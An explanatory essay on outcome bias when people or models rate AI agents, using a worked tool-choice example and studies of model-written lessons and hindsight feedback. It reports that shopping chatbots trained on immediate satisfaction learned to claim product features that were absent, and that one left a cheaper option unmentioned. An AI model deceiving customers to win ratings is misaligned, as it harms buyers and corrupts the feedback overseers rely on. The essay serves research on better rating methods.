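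In these studies people judged other people, and they may judge robots differently. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, asked 513 people about a farm manager called Jarvis, who was a human, a company or an AI-driven robot. Jarvis uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Then either heavy rain dilutes the pollution to a harmless level, or a dry season leaves many people ill.

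Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution had a large effect on how wrong people thought the action was, and the weather had a small effect. People blamed the robot less when the harm occurred than when it didn't. Stuart and Kneer suggest that people may not want to excuse the humans responsible. The evidence for this reversal is thin (p = 0.047 when the robot knew and 0.078 when it didn't), and blaming an agent is different from rating how well it chose. The study is a reason not to assume that the surgery results apply unchanged to robots.

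### An option that works nine times in ten

Suppose an agent has to choose a tool for a nightly data export. Tool A works nine times in ten and tool B six times in ten, and no one can tell in advance which nights will fail. The agent picks A, and the export fails.

A rater who gives 1 for success and 0 for failure has just given the right choice the lowest score. Over many nights, though, A averages 0.9 and B averages 0.6. After n trials of each tool, the typical error in the measured gap is

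√((0.9 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.4) / n) = √(0.33 / n).

That is 0.57 after one trial of each, almost twice the true gap of 0.3. The noise that luck adds here shrinks with more trials, to 0.06 after a hundred.

An extra penalty for every failure doesn't change the ranking either. If each failure subtracts a further c points, A is worth 0.9 − 0.1c and B is worth 0.6 − 0.4c, so A's lead grows with c.

The trouble starts when the rater says what the agent should have done. Suppose the rater endorses the chosen tool after every success, and after every failure writes, "You should have known. Use the other one." The learner trains to pick whichever tool the rater endorsed. When it picks A, the rater endorses B on one night in ten. The learner can't tell those nights from the rest, so after a round of training it picks B 10% of the time. When it picks B, the rater endorses B again on six nights in ten. If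 q is the share of nights on which the learner picks B, the share after the next round is

0.1 × (1 − q) + 0.6 × q,

which settles at q = 0.2. The agent now succeeds on 84% of nights instead of 90%. Collecting a million corrections would only teach it the 20% more exactly. This is the fork in the road again, except that the hidden fact lies in the future.

Scores can have the same bias if the rater blames some failures more than others. Suppose the agent can run a check that lowers its score by 0.05 and reveals nothing about whether the export will work. A rater who thinks the failures were foreseeable takes off an extra point when the agent failed without checking first. Using A then scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average without the check and 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 with it. The agent learns to run a useless check every night, which is another case of overjustification.

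Failure can still be informative. If half of all agents pick A and half pick B, and the rater sees only that an export failed, the chance that the agent picked B rises from 50% to 80%. But a rater who sees that the agent picked A, and already knows both tools' records, learns nothing more about the choice from one failure.

### Lessons that models write after bad luck

An experiment with current language models resembles this example. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) created 256 tasks with two tools each. The better tool had worked in 80–93% of several hundred recorded runs and the worse one in 50–70%. A model read about a run in which the better tool had failed by chance and wrote a lesson for next time. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson, the full record and the last result, and picked a tool.

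Across 11 models, the fresh session picked the worse tool in 11.6% of cases. When an irrelevant note replaced the lesson, and the record and last result stayed the same, it did so in only 0.4%. With the lesson, Qwen 3.8 Max picked the worse tool 39.1% of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Lucky successes of the worse tool had almost no such effect.

Some of these choices are defensible, because a recent failure might mean that a tool has just broken. The lesson's effect was 18.1 percentage points where the record left that possibility open, and 4.2 points where the record described failures as independent and the choices were therefore clear mistakes.

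The lessons came from an existing system, ReasoningBank, which instructs the writer to give recovery procedures for failed runs. This gives the writer a reason to recommend a change even when none is needed. Nakayashiki tried two alternatives. Telling the writer to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand cut the rate of worse choices from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using the same instruction for successes and failures, and allowing the writer to say that nothing needed to change, cut it to 3.1%. The second alternative changes two things, so either could be responsible for the drop. Neither alternative helped every model.

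The models received these lessons as text in a prompt and were not retrained on them. The lessons still resemble a rater's written feedback, and they show that using a model as the rater doesn't avoid the problem. Nakayashiki also cites a replication in which language models showed much larger hindsight effects than people did when judging legal responsibility.

### Rating before the consequences are known

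Hiding outcomes from raters can also lead them to reward false claims. If a chatbot wrongly tells a shopper that a cheap television has 8K resolution, the shopper will be pleased with the chatbot, at least until the television arrives and the shopper discovers the error.

In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues studied this problem with chatbots that advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each customer chooses among three options and has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution. The chatbot can read a table of every option's features, but the customer can't. The researchers measured the customer's true benefit as follows:

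- buying nothing: 0
- buying something that misses the requirement: −1
- buying something that meets it: the lowest price among suitable options divided by the price paid

A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and supplied the training feedback by comparing conversations with two shops' chatbots. Under immediate feedback, it judged the conversations right after the customer's decision. Under "partial hindsight", it first learned whether the purchase met the requirement. The researchers simulated these outcomes because making real people live with bad purchases would be slow and unfair.

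When trained with immediate feedback, one shopping chatbot reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' true benefit averaged −0.71. It had learned to claim features that the products lacked. When it was trained with partial hindsight, satisfaction was 0.41 and true benefit was 0.18. Using a much smaller model to simulate the outcomes still gave a true benefit of 0.12. The simulator can help without being very accurate because it can work without reading the sales talk, so the chatbot can't improve the simulated result just by raising the customer's hopes.

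The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two trained chatbots. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy, and buyers rated it again after learning whether the product met their requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
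| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the result, people could hardly tell the chatbots apart. This is good evidence that immediate satisfaction is a poor guide to the quality of advice in this setting, but weaker evidence about training on human hindsight, because the training feedback came from a simulated customer. In a separate check on ten scenarios, the simulated customer's preferences matched those of the majority of 30 people every time.

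Raters with partial hindsight could also miss that a chatbot had left out a cheaper option. In one failure case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot recommended a $950 model and didn't mention a suitable one at $770. The customer learned only that the dishwasher they bought had adjustable racks, so they had no reason to give a lower rating.

### When hindsight is fair

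Knowing the outcome misleads people who judge surgeons and helps people who judge shopping chatbots. The difference is whether the learner already had the information that the outcome gives the rater. The surgeon couldn't know which patients would die, so a rater who knows has information the surgeon lacked. The chatbot had the product's resolution in its table when it made its false claim, so the later result told the rater something the chatbot already knew.

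The shop's raters could also have checked the chatbot's claims against the feature table, which would let them catch a false claim before anyone buys anything. The study didn't test this, but it would avoid punishing honest advice that turns out badly. Suppose a chatbot correctly says that a television's resolution isn't listed, and the customer buys the television anyway and is disappointed. The customer might give the chatbot a 1, but a rater with the table would see that it did nothing wrong.

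Raters need to see a result to judge whether it was good. Results averaged over enough trials also show which choices work, but they are a poor guide when trials are few or disasters are rare. Suppose an agent deletes old files without making a backup, and this destroys something important once in a hundred runs. There is an 82% chance that 20 runs will pass without a loss, in which case a rater who scores only results will see a fast, tidy agent. A rater who judges the decision can object to the missing backup on the first run.

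### Asking two questions instead of one

Raters could use a form that separates the decision from the result. Software would cut the agent's transcript at the moment of choice, so the rater would see everything the agent had and nothing that came later. The rater would say whether the choice was reasonable, and the software would lock that answer. The rater would then see what happened and rate how good the result was for the user. If the result was bad, the rater would also name the item in the earlier record that pointed to it, or answer "none".

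The order matters because Baron and Hershey asked participants only about the decision, and the outcome still affected their answers. The "none" option is based on Nakayashiki's results, in which the writers who were allowed to recommend no change did the least harm. Aiyer and colleagues also cite Sezer and colleagues (2016), who reduced outcome bias by drawing people's attention to the decision-maker's intentions before they gave their ratings.

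Each of these studies tests at most part of the form. The shopping study collected satisfaction ratings before and after the result, but never asked raters whether the advice was reasonable. None of the studies trained a learner on separate scores for decisions and results. The two export tools would make a simple test, since their success rates are known. Half of the raters would judge each choice before seeing the result, and half afterwards. Researchers would then train one agent on each set of judgements and count how often each agent picked the better tool.
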